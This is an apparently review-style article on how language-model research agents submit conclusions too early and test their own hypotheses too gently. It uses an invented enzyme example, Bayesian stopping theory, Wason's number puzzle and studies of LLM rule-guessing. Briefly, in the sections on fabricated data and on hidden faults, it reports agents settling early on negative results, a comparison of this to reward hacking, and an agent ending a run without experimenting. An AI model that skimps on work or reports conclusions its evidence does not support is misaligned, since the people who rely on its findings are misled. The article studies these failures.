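# Premature submission and self-confirming exploration in language-model agents that generate hypotheses

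## How an agent proposes, tests and submits a hypothesis, and where it goes wrong

A discovery agent is a language model that works in a loop, proposing hypotheses, running experiments on them and reporting a conclusion. Researchers have used such agents to study questions in chemistry, physics and machine learning, sometimes for days at a time with little human help. Two recurring faults are reporting a conclusion before the evidence can settle the question, and choosing and interpreting experiments in ways that protect the agent's first guess.

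An invented example shows both premature submission and self-confirming exploration. An agent has to find out how the speed of an enzyme reaction depends on the concentration, c, of the substance the enzyme acts on. It may take twenty measurements, each accurate to within 0.05. At concentrations of 1, 2 and 3 it measures speeds of 2.00, 3.96 and 5.88, and it fits a straight line through zero, speed = 1.97c. It then checks the line at 2.5, where the line predicts 4.92 and the agent measures 4.93. The agent reports that speed is proportional to concentration, with sixteen measurements unused. The true law is speed = 200c/(99 + c), which is nearly straight at low concentrations and flattens as the enzyme reaches its capacity. At a concentration of 100 the line predicts 197 but the true speed is about 100, so a single measurement there would have shown that the reported law was wrong.

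### The loop and its parts

An agent that generates hypotheses works in five steps: it proposes a hypothesis, chooses an experiment, observes the outcome, revises the hypothesis, and submits it. It may repeat the middle three steps many times before submitting, and it may also skip steps.

The loop is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to discriminate among them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics, and revised the probability of each hypothesis from the results. Revision was a step in Adam's program, so the robot could not skip it.

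A language-model agent consists of a base model, the language model itself, and a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), the program around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory and rules for when a run ends. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold as a loop that formats prompts, passes the model's requests to the tools, adds each observation to the conversation history and repeats until a stopping rule applies. Within the limits set by the scaffold, the base model chooses what to test next and interprets the results, and it may never write down its current beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) recorded one agent that went from hypothesis to test to evidence, then to further hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and updating it.

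The agent also has a budget, which limits the experiments, turns, time or money it may use before it must answer. In the enzyme run, the budget was twenty measurements. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance of computing power for experiments.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem in a way that covers both simulated physics and enzyme chemistry. The agent tries to find a hidden law, f*, which the evaluators know. A hypothesis h is a rule that predicts an outcome h(x) for any experiment x. When the agent runs experiment x, the environment returns an outcome y, which depends on x and f* and may include noise. The agent's history is the list of everything it has done and seen so far.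 At each step, the agent can propose or revise a hypothesis, run another experiment, or ask to submit. The run ends with a final hypothesis ĥ, and the evaluators compute its error, δ(ĥ, f*). The aim is to minimize the average error within an experiment budget B.

The agent never sees f*, so it cannot compute δ and must judge its hypothesis from its own history. Submission is one of the agent's actions, so the same model that proposed the hypothesis also decides when it has been tested enough. Unused budget has no value under this objective, so the enzyme agent gained nothing by submitting with sixteen measurements left.

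### Stopping too soon, giving up too soon, and testing too gently

Premature submission means reporting a conclusion while budget remains and the evidence does not yet separate that conclusion from plausible rivals. Both conditions are necessary. An agent that must answer after using its last measurement is short of evidence but has not submitted prematurely, and an agent that stops early because it has ruled out the plausible rivals has been efficient. A correct conclusion can still be premature. If the enzyme law had really been a straight line, reporting it after four neighbouring points would have been just as premature, because the agent would have been right only by luck.

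Studies define premature commitment differently. *DeepRewind* (2026), a study of agents that gather evidence from the web, counts a commitment as premature if the agent accepts it and evidence from later in the same run invalidates it. This is easy to measure, but it misses agents that stop looking, such as the enzyme agent, which found nothing further. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) treats settling on an interpretation as normal, and calls it premature only if the agent has not yet collected or used evidence that would have led it to a different one. This definition fits the enzyme case better, and it also covers the worse case of an agent that already has the evidence but hasn't used it. In *CausaLab* (2026), a simulated laboratory where agents work out which variables influence which, many failures came from agents that committed without checking whether their proposed model explained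 the data they had already collected.

An agent can also make the reverse mistake, premature abandonment, by dropping a hypothesis or settling for a negative result on too little evidence. Kirgis and colleagues observed agents rejecting reasonable hypotheses after small tests that had little power to detect a real effect. An observer can easily mistake this for rigour because the agent appears to be refuting its own ideas.

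Self-confirming exploration means choosing or interpreting experiments in ways that are unlikely to overturn the current hypothesis even if it is false. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), most earlier work on confirmation bias in language models looked at how a model weighs arguments about a claim it has been given. An agent that explores on its own can go wrong earlier, when it chooses what evidence to collect. In the check at 2.5, for example, the line predicts 4.92 and the true curve predicts 4.93, a difference too small for the instrument to detect. A measurement at 100 would have been a discriminating experiment, one for which rival hypotheses predict different outcomes. An agent can also go wrong when it interprets the result. It might measure at 100, get a value near 100 where its line predicts 197, and blame the instrument. Neither habit is always a fault, because instruments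 do fail and, under some conditions, it is sound to test a hypothesis where it predicts success.

Weak tests and early stopping reinforce each other. The line and the curve predict almost the same result at 2.5, so a measurement there should not favor either. An agent that counts successful predictions will still treat it as support for its hypothesis. A few more checks at 1.5 and 2.2 would raise its confidence further, and an agent that stops when its confidence is high will then stop. Stopping early also makes a stronger test less likely, because an agent that used its other sixteen measurements might have tried a high concentration by accident.

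The same thing can happen after an agent gives up on an idea. In one run that Kirgis and colleagues describe, the agent dropped its planned positive finding after an early test showed no effect, then used its computing power to repeat the negative finding with more models. It tested a rival method only after a bad review, and that test overturned the main claim of the agent's paper.

### Fabricated data and broken code are different problems

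In the enzyme run every number is real and the fit is correct. A check for invented data or faulty code would pass it.

Yu and colleagues sorted failed runs into four types of error. Grounding errors are claims that the agent's own data do not support, including misread and fabricated outcomes. An exploration error is keeping to a narrow set of hypotheses or failing to follow up a relevant direction. A cognitive error is failing to revise a belief after recognising evidence against it. Implementation errors include crashed programs and miscopied formulas. Self-confirming exploration overlaps mostly with exploration and cognitive errors. The overlap with grounding errors is smaller and occurs when an agent misreads an outcome in favour of its hypothesis.

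Kirgis and colleagues went through the raw model calls and the code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents also managed the engineering, including hundreds of experiments on rented processors. Experts who had worked on the same research questions still rejected both of the agents' papers. A few collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result resembles reward hacking, which is getting a good score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. The study used a narrower definition that required deception.

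### Who decides that the work is done

Agents have had great success where an external check determines when the work is finished. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents took 88 hours to solve it and another 17 to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after confirming that the statement was the right one, that the code compiled, and that it was a valid proof of exactly that statement.

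Premature submission does little damage under these conditions. The checker rejects an unfinished proof and the agents carry on, so their confidence hardly matters. OpenAI's set-up also offered some protection against a bad first guess. It assigned the proof and disproof versions of the problem to separate groups of agents and encouraged the groups to try different approaches.

A fixed score can serve a similar purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite several tasks, including training small language models, in which a program scores every attempt and agents have beaten human experts. But a good score is evidence only of what the score measures. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which studies an agent playing unfamiliar games without being told the rules, points out that an agent can complete a level while several explanations of the game remain open. The agents in *CausaLab* could likewise predict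 a held-out value correctly from an incomplete or wrong account of the mechanism. This is harmless if only the prediction matters, but an agent meant to find the mechanism has to judge for itself whether it has done so.

Much research has no equivalent of a proof checker to detect that a rival explanation is still possible. Someone has to choose the candidate hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and recognise when an approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents cannot do this by optimising a known metric. Premature submission and self-confirming exploration do their harm in this kind of research. Simulated laboratories reproduce the situation on a small scale. The evaluators have a score, but the agent must decide when to submit without seeing it.

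### Why the faults are hard to see from outside

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an obvious case of premature submission. An agent wrote down a hypothesis and a way to falsify it, then ended its run after four turns and about 65 seconds without running an experiment. It announced that it was ready for the next instruction, and it scored zero.

The enzyme agent would leave a tidier result. Its report would accurately describe four measurements, all within error of a straight line. To find the fault, a reader has to think of measuring at 100 and notice that the agent didn't. Neither the paper nor the logs include experiments the agent never ran, though the logs at least show what it did instead and how much budget it had left.

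Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much access to the logs and code helps a language model audit the output of automated research systems. The model checked for four related flaws, such as reporting only the experiments that came out well. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it had only the final paper, and 74% when it had the logs and code as well. The study did not test for the two faults discussed here, and a test that nobody ran is probably harder to spot than a result that somebody left out.

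A correct answer can also hide flawed reasoning, because an agent can reach it by a lucky guess. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore argue that evaluating outcomes alone cannot detect failures of reasoning. Even an explicit record of an agent's beliefs may not show whether it reasoned well. Takahara and Mizoguchi had an agent write down how probable it thought each hypothesis was, before and after testing, and saw two possible explanations for the result. Either the agent had given high starting probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it had not tested its favourites severely enough to overturn them.

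Evidence about the faults therefore has to come from studies that examine the steps within a run or control what there is to find. Rule-guessing games borrowed from psychology let researchers classify every test an agent chooses, and simulated laboratories add measurements and a budget. Researchers can also alter an agent's data or transcript (the full record of its reasoning, actions and observations) to see whether its conclusion changes. Observed research projects are more realistic, but there are few of them. Trials of countermeasures compare agents with and without a change in how they search or submit. All these studies need a standard for what the agent should have done, because stopping early and testing its own guess are sometimes correct.

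## When stopping early or testing one's own guess is a mistake: the theory

### Wason's number puzzle

The best-known experiment on how people test their own guesses uses a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reason for choosing each set, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The rule was that the three numbers had to be in increasing order.

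Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced anything. One student tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103. All three sets fitted, and she announced that the rule was adding two each time. She had made only positive tests, which are tests of sets that should fit if the hypothesis is true. Every set that goes up in twos is also increasing, so no number of these tests could have shown her that she was wrong.

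The 22 students who went wrong also stopped sooner, trying 3.7 sets on average before announcing a rule, against 8.0 for the six who were right first time. Wason also checked each set against the reasons the student had given so far. The ratio of sets that conflicted with those reasons to sets that agreed with them averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. After a wrong announcement, the next set a student tried still fitted the rejected rule in more than half of cases, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

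Wason's students had some reason to announce early, though. He had asked them to use as few sets as possible, and a wrong announcement did little harm because he told them it was wrong and let them continue. Thirteen students made exactly one wrong announcement, and ten of them then got the rule right. They may have been using the announcement as a test. Wason considered a similar explanation for the nine students who announced two or more wrong rules, but thought it unlikely because trying a set that breaks one's own rule is not difficult. A discovery agent that can submit only once cannot correct a wrong answer after submitting it.

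### When a positive test can refute a guess

Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that positive tests are often a good way to check a hypothesis. They fail in Wason's puzzle because the usual guess is too narrow. In other cases a positive test can refute the guess, and sometimes only a positive test can. The table compares the guess "numbers increasing by two" with five possible true rules. A negative test is a set for which the guess predicts a "no".

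| How the guess relates to the truth | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Any increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits the rule |
| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits |
| Too broad | Consecutive even numbers, increasing | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | No |
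| No overlap | Decreasing numbers | Yes: every positive test does | Yes: 6, 4, 2 fits |
| Correct | Numbers increasing by two | No | No |

The case with no overlap cannot arise in Wason's puzzle, because 2, 4, 6 fits both the guess and the truth. Someone with a new hypothesis usually cannot know which of the other cases applies. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish between testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "no" and testing cases where it is most likely to fail. People use "trying to disprove a hypothesis" to mean either one, but the two are not generally equivalent, as they are in Wason's puzzle.

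Positive tests are more likely than negative tests to refute a guess when the property is rare and the guess picks out about the right number of cases. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and that a doctor's guess about who has it also picks out 100 people, 50 of them correctly. If the doctor examines someone the guess picks out (a positive test), the chance of finding an error is 50 in 100. If the doctor examines someone else (a negative test), the chance is 50 in 9,900, or about one in 200. In general, if the guess and the truth each cover a share t of all cases, a positive test is (1 − t)/t times as likely to refute the guess as a negative test, which is 99 times in this example.

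Wason's puzzle violates the assumption about size. Klayman and Ha estimate that about one in six sequences of three numbers is increasing, if the numbers come from a large range. Only a tiny fraction of sequences go up in twos.

The choice of test also depends on which mistake matters more. An employer that mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check on the people it hires, which is a positive test. With a serious infectious disease, re-examining people who tested negative is more important, in case the test missed someone.

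In noisy experiments, one failed prediction no longer conclusively refutes a hypothesis, and a successful prediction is some evidence for it. Klayman and Ha show that much the same advice holds. The tester should estimate how often each kind of test would contradict the hypothesis, subtract how often it would contradict even the best possible hypothesis, and choose the kind with the larger difference.

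The enzyme agent needs a different guide for choosing tests, because its straight line predicts a speed at every concentration rather than a "yes" or "no". A test's usefulness depends on how far apart the rival predictions are, compared with the measurement error.

### How much a measurement should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For two rival hypotheses, it says:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

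The prior odds compare how probable the two hypotheses were thought to be before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A result that both hypotheses predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, pairs familiar physical laws with slightly altered ones. In one pair, force falls with distance r as 1/r² under the familiar inverse-square law and as 1/r^2.3 under the altered law. As a worked example, suppose the altered law is true, but an agent starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the inverse-square law over the altered one. The agent can compare the force at a distance of 1 with the force at any other distance. Each comparison has an independent, normally distributed error of 5% (strictly, 0.05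 in the logarithm of the ratio), whatever the distance.

The agent first compares distances of 1 and 1.1. The inverse-square law predicts that the force at 1 is 1.210 times as strong, and the altered law predicts 1.245 times. These predictions differ by 2.9%, or 0.57 of the typical error. If the two predictions are d typical errors apart, the median likelihood ratio in favour of the true law is e^(d²/2), which here is 1.18. For ten such tests, the median ratio is 1.18¹⁰, or about 5, which lowers the odds in favour of the wrong law from 100 to 1 to about 20 to 1. In about 18% of runs, the ten tests would by chance favour the wrong law.

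Then the agent compares distances of 1 and 10. The inverse-square law predicts a ratio of 100, and the altered law predicts about 200. The predictions are now almost 14 typical errors apart, and the formula gives a likelihood ratio of around 10^41 for a single measurement. That figure overstates the evidence because it ignores the possibility that the instrument is broken. But even if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault, and a fault would always produce a measured ratio of about 200, the likelihood ratio would still be about 1,000. That is enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 against the true law into 10 to 1 in its favour. Repeating the measurement would remove most of the remaining doubt, provided that the same fault was unlikely to recur.

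An agent that only counted successes would take the ten nearby tests as strong support for the inverse-square law. Suppose it counts a prediction as successful if the measurement falls within two typical errors of it. The law is false here, but it would pass about 92% of nearby tests, compared with about 95% if it were true. Nine passes out of ten are therefore almost no evidence that it is true.

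Given that prior and those ten results, the agent should still think that the inverse-square law is probably right. Its mistake is to keep measuring where the two laws nearly agree, or to stop testing when a better test is available.

The best place to measure also depends on the instrument. The example assumes that the error stays at 5% even when the force is 100 times weaker. Suppose instead that the force at a distance of 1 is already known, and that every other measurement has a fixed error equal to 5% of that force. At a distance of 10, the two predictions would then differ by only a tenth of the error, so measuring there would be even less useful than measuring at 1.1. The best distance would be about 1.6. The agent therefore has to work out what each hypothesis predicts and how accurately it can measure the difference, because choosing the most extreme value doesn't always work.

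An agent can also learn a lot without learning which hypothesis is true. In the enzyme run, measurements at 1, 2 and 3 determine the slope of the line but don't show whether the relationship is linear. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) simulated a related problem with an agent that chooses experiments by how much it expects to learn. When the agent valued only information about the parameters and current state within each model, it eliminated many implausible models but still had not separated two plausible hypotheses after 32 trials. To separate the remaining models, it also had to value information about which model was right.

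### When another experiment is worth its cost

A good experiment may still cost more than it is worth. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives the example of a firm that pays £5 to have an analyst read a document and saves £200 in litigation for each relevant document the analyst finds. Reading the next document is therefore worth the money if it has more than a one in 40 chance of being relevant.

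Likewise, the value of an experiment is the expected improvement in the final decision, and the agent should keep experimenting while that exceeds the cost. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a version of this rule for scientific agents that also accounts for later experiments. The agent compares the expected value of reporting now with the expected value, after subtracting costs, of running each possible experiment and then continuing in the best way, which may mean stopping straight afterwards. It stops when reporting now is worth at least as much as the best of these options.

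In the force example, suppose that a correct report is worth 100 points and a wrong one is worth nothing. After ten nearby tests, the agent is about 95% sure of the inverse-square law, so reporting it is worth about 95 points. The distant test would almost certainly reveal the right law and raise that to nearly 100, so it is worth running if it deducts less than about 5 points. Even perfect information could add only 5 points, so if every useful experiment deducted more than that, the agent should report at once. If a wrong report did harm worth 1,000 points, the distant test would be worth about 54.

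One more nearby test has almost no value. It would change which law the agent reports only if the reading were almost five typical errors beyond what even the altered law predicts, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026), which deals with agents choosing between possible repairs, makes the general point that if a test only provides information, and the same choice is best after every possible outcome, the test has no value for that decision.

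But looking only one test ahead can make an agent stop too soon. Fifty more nearby tests would raise the value of the agent's report by about 4 points, even though a single one would add almost nothing. If distant tests were impossible and nearby ones used few resources, running all fifty could be worthwhile. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* acknowledges this weakness in its own one-step lookahead rule.

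Stopping early is rational if the remaining experiments cannot change the report or would use more resources than their likely benefit justifies. It can also be rational if a wrong answer is easy to correct, as it was for Wason's students. An agent that only has to predict the force at distances between 1 and 1.1 could stop after very few tests, because both laws give nearly the same predictions there, but an agent that has to find the law would need more tests.

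When experiments within the budget carry no penalty, as was the case for the enzyme agent, an agent that interprets results correctly should keep experimenting as long as any available experiment, or series of experiments, might change its answer. By that standard, reporting the inverse-square law after ten nearby tests is premature if the distant test is still available, even though the agent is 95% sure.

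### Checking after every batch

An agent can also mislead itself by deciding when to stop based on how the results look, which is called optional stopping. Suppose a researcher compares two medical treatments that are equally good. At the conventional 5% significance level, a single test will find a difference that isn't there 5% of the time. The data arrive in five equal batches. After each batch, the researcher tests all the data so far, and stops and reports a difference as soon as the test is significant.

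With five checks, the chance of a false positive is 14%, according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978). With two checks it is 8%, with ten it is 19%, and with a hundred it is 37%. A researcher who keeps collecting data and checking indefinitely will eventually get a false positive. Five separate experiments would give at least one false positive about 23% of the time. The figure for five checks is lower because each check includes the data from the previous ones, so the results tend to agree.

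The problem arises when a significant result ends the experiment but a disappointing one leads to more data. A discovery agent makes this mistake if it keeps adding training runs until its new method beats the old one and then reports the difference. Every number in its report may be accurate, and the significance test may be the right one for an experiment of fixed size. A reader could spot the fault only by knowing how many times the agent had checked the results.

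Pocock's remedy is to decide on the number of checks in advance and set a stricter standard for each. With five checks, a significance level of 1.58% each time keeps the overall risk at 5%. His example is a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth check, tumours had shrunk in 53% of patients on one combination and 34% on the other. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it missed the stricter standard. Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. Statisticians have also developed tests that stay valid however often the experimenter checks the data.

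Under Bayes' rule, the odds need no correction for optional stopping, however often the experimenter checks the data, because the likelihood ratio depends on the data and not on why the experimenter stopped collecting them. But this only helps an agent that has sensible priors, includes all its data, even the disappointing batches, and calculates the odds instead of stopping when it feels confident.

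### Working with several hypotheses

An agent needs at least two hypotheses before it can look for an experiment that distinguishes between them. The enzyme agent had only one, the straight line, so nothing prompted it to work out where a line and a curve would differ.

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, the geologist T. C. Chamberlin (1897) warned that researchers who work with a single theory become attached to it, as parents do to a child, and start to press the facts to fit it. He recommended developing several hypotheses at once and giving each a fair chance. More than one may be right. A summary by SERC, a science-education centre at Carleton College, gives the example of the Great Lakes, which were probably formed by a combination of rivers, glaciers and movements of the earth's crust. The summary also notes a drawback of the method, that researchers take longer to reach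 and report a conclusion.

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned this into a routine:

1. Think of alternative hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them.
3. Carry it out carefully enough to get a clear result.
4. Repeat the process with more detailed versions of whatever survives.

Platt believed that molecular biology was advancing so quickly because its researchers worked this way. For example, after James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA has two strands, biologists could ask whether the strands separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl designed an experiment that showed they do. Platt also suggested asking of any theory what experiment could disprove it.

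*Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?* reports complaints that Platt's history idealised the fields he admired. Geomorphology Research's *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* describes an essay by a critic named Johnson, who argued that thinking of every possible explanation is impractical. In his view, a diverse community of scientists may achieve Chamberlin's goal over time, but no individual does. Developers of agents can try to imitate such a community, as OpenAI did when it had separate groups work on proving and disproving the Navier–Stokes problem, but this is harder when nobody knows what the alternatives are.

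### When every hypothesis on the list is wrong

Bayes' rule in odds form compares only the hypotheses it is given. Suppose the force falls as 1/r^2.3, but the agent has considered only 1/r² and 1/r³. It makes the distant measurement and gets a ratio of about 200, where its hypotheses predict 100 and 1,000. Under the same assumptions about error as before, the likelihood ratio favours 1/r² by more than 10^180 to 1. Yet the 1/r² prediction is off by almost 14 typical errors, and is favoured only because the 1/r³ prediction is off by 32. Here a more accurate instrument would make the agent even more confident of the wrong law.

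An agent can discover that its list of models is inadequate by checking whether even the best one fits the data. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) points out that standard methods for choosing experiments omit this check because they assume that one of the listed models is right. The paper's system chooses experiments that separate the models, but also measures how badly the best one fits. If the misfit exceeds a threshold, the system reports that the list is inadequate and withdraws any tentative conclusion. Shah and Kartik set the threshold from the misfit that ordinary noise produces when the right model is on the list.

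They tested the system on three simulated mechanisms for how a drug moves through the body, none of which was on its list. Each time, it first picked a listed model, then withdrew that choice as more data came in. In a comparison case where the right model was on the list, it kept its answer. They also applied the misfit check to 40 positive claims published by A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory. The check flagged all four claims that a later manual analysis had found inconclusive, but also four of the 36 that the analysis had confirmed. Half of its warnings were therefore false alarms, and four inconclusive claims are too few to show how often it would miss one.

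A check like this can find a misfit only if the data contain one. The enzyme agent's line fitted all four of its measurements, so the line would have passed the check. Besides a way of noticing errors, the agent needs an experiment that might expose one. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) makes a similar argument about whole research programmes. An automated system might generate thousands of plausible projects that all rest on the same mistaken assumption, so laboratories should reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn it.

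This theory does not show how language-model agents actually behave. Chauhan does not claim to know what probabilities a model assigns internally, and without them nobody can tell from an early stop alone whether the agent was careless or had a strong prior and a good reason to save money. Researchers can remove some of this doubt by choosing the hidden law, making experiments free and recording every test. The simplest way to start is to give language models Wason's puzzle.

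## Rule-guessing experiments borrowed from psychology

### Wason's puzzle with language models

*Failing to Falsify*, a study from New York University, turned Wason's number puzzle into a test for language models. Researchers gave a model three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. The model guessed the rule, proposed three more numbers and learned whether they fitted, then guessed again, for 45 rounds. Nobody told it whether its guesses were right. An episode was a success if any guess matched the rule.

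Each set of starting numbers fitted four different rules. For example, −27, 8 and 27 are all cubes, at least one of them is odd, exactly two are odd, and the gap between the first two is bigger than the gap between the last two. The researchers used 20 sets and ran one episode with each of the four rules as the hidden rule, for a total of 80 episodes.

The measure of bias was Wason's ratio, here the number of negative tests divided by the number of positive ones. A ratio of 1 means equal numbers of each, and 0.14 means about one test in eight was negative. The ratio excludes any tests a model ran after guessing correctly in that episode.

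One sample episode began with 12, −36 and −36, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. The model guessed that the second and third numbers had to be equal. It tested 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6. Both fitted the hidden rule, and the model repeated its guess after each test. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have refuted the guess, because those numbers fit the hidden rule even though the last two differ.

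The study covered eight models. Three of them ran both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out long working before it answers, so there were eleven settings. The table gives success rates for eight of these settings on the plain puzzle and on two modified prompts.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Ratio, plain puzzle | Success, plain puzzle | Success, Dual-Goal | Success, Think-in-Opposites |
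|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.35 | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.15 | 21% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 0.72 | 23% | 13% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.19 | 34% | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.50 | 33% | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.14 | 41% | 60% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.25 | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

In all eleven settings, the models made more positive tests than negative ones. On the plain puzzle, GPT-4o gained nothing from testing. It solved nine of the 80 episodes, each with its first guess, before running any tests. In the other 71 episodes, it ran a total of about 3,200 tests and never found the right rule.

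### Two remedies developed for people

Psychologists had already found ways to make people test their guesses more rigorously, and the researchers adapted two of them as prompts. Dual-Goal asks the model to find two rules, one for "DAX" sets, which fit the hidden rule, and one for "MED" sets, which are all the others. The answer to each test is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". A set that breaks the model's DAX rule may therefore be an example of MED rather than just a failure. In a sample episode with the same starting numbers as before, the model tested 2, 4, 6, learned that this was DAX, and changed its guess to "all three numbers are even".

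Think-in-Opposites prompts the model to pick one feature of the previous example, make up a set that is opposite in that respect, and test whether the new set still fits the rule. If it does, the feature is probably irrelevant.

The paper's headline result, an average rise in success from 42% to 56% with these prompts, covers only the six settings with extended reasoning. In those settings, Dual-Goal raised average success to 57% and Think-in-Opposites raised it to 55%. In the five settings without extended reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised average success from 19% to 25%, while Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%.

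Dual-Goal hurt Qwen3-32B most when the model ran without extended reasoning, cutting its success rate from 33% to 10%. More than half of that drop occurred before the model ran any tests, because its first guess was right in 23% of episodes with the plain prompt and only 10% with Dual-Goal. The drop was therefore probably due in part to the more complicated instructions, and not only to how the model explored.

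Even for the best model, the effect depended on the kind of rule. With Dual-Goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 40% to 93% on rules about positive and negative numbers, but fell from 87% to 53% on rules about odd and even numbers. Each kind had only 15 episodes, so these figures are rough.

### Training the habit into a model

A prompt helps only when someone thinks to use it, so the researchers tried fine-tuning (further training on examples). They collected 72,000 tests that a model had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained models to propose the same tests under the plain prompt.

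Qwen3-32B, trained on its own examples, rose from 41% to 64%, slightly above what the prompt alone had achieved. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% with its own examples, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and to 59% with examples from the 32B model. It also reached 44% with examples that the 32B model had produced under the plain prompt, but its ratio hardly changed. More than half of its gain from 21% to 59% therefore came from copying a stronger model and did not depend on the remedy.

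The researchers then tested the trained models on the Blicket test, which psychologists designed for children. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the player must work out which objects are blickets and what rule the machine follows. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77% after training, while the original model scored 86% with a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for this test. Qwen3-8B went from 32% to 34% after training on its own examples, and no version of it improved by more than chance could explain.

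On mathematics problems, only the smaller model clearly improved after training on the number puzzle. The researchers told each model when its answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times. Qwen3-8B's final score rose from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, and from 30% to 40% on a harder set called Beyond AIME. Qwen3-32B's scores rose from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, but these gains were too small to rule out chance.

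Neither model showed a clear gain on both new tasks. The mathematics result is also only loosely related to self-confirming exploration, because the model only had to try something different after being told it was wrong, which is useful but easier than looking for evidence against its own answer.

### What the ratio misses

Among settings with extended reasoning, those with higher ratios tended to solve more episodes, and the same was true among settings without it. But testing guesses too gently does not fully explain why models fail, because extended reasoning raised success and lowered the ratio for all three Qwen models. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-14B solved 34% of episodes instead of 23%, while its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. Some other ability must have improved, perhaps thinking of better rules or making better use of the answers.

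The ratio also counts every positive test towards bias, even one that refutes the guess. If the model guesses "all cubes" when the hidden rule is "at least one odd number", a test of −8, 8, 64 fits the guess but gets a "no".

Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests fail when the guess is too narrow, and the researchers acknowledge that their hidden rules were generally broad. For example, "at least one odd number" fits seven-eighths of all possible sets. A few rules were very narrow ("all cubes" fits about one set in 11,000), but the starting numbers always fitted broader rules too. A model that based its guess on the most striking feature of those numbers would usually have guessed too narrowly. Positive testing would do much less harm in a field where first guesses tend to be too broad. A ratio of 0.14 therefore describes how a model behaved in this puzzle and is weak evidence of how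 biased it would be elsewhere.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the three Qwen models, with extended reasoning, a list of candidate rules and told them each was equally likely. The models had only four tests and five guesses. Think-in-Opposites raised the ratio from 0.55 to 0.92 for the smallest model and roughly doubled it for the other two, to about 2. Success rose from 69% to 78% for the smallest model but stayed between 77% and 79% for the others. The researchers attribute this to the task being too easy for the method of testing to matter much.

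The list seems to have helped far more. Under the plain prompt, the models solved 69% to 79% of episodes with the list, compared with 21% to 41% in the original puzzle, where they had 45 tests. The comparison is loose, because the rules were different and five guesses from a short list will often include the right one by luck. Still, it suggests that much of the difficulty was in thinking of the right rule. An observer can't distinguish an agent that cannot think of a rival rule from one that is attached to its first idea.

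### Choosing tests and interpreting them

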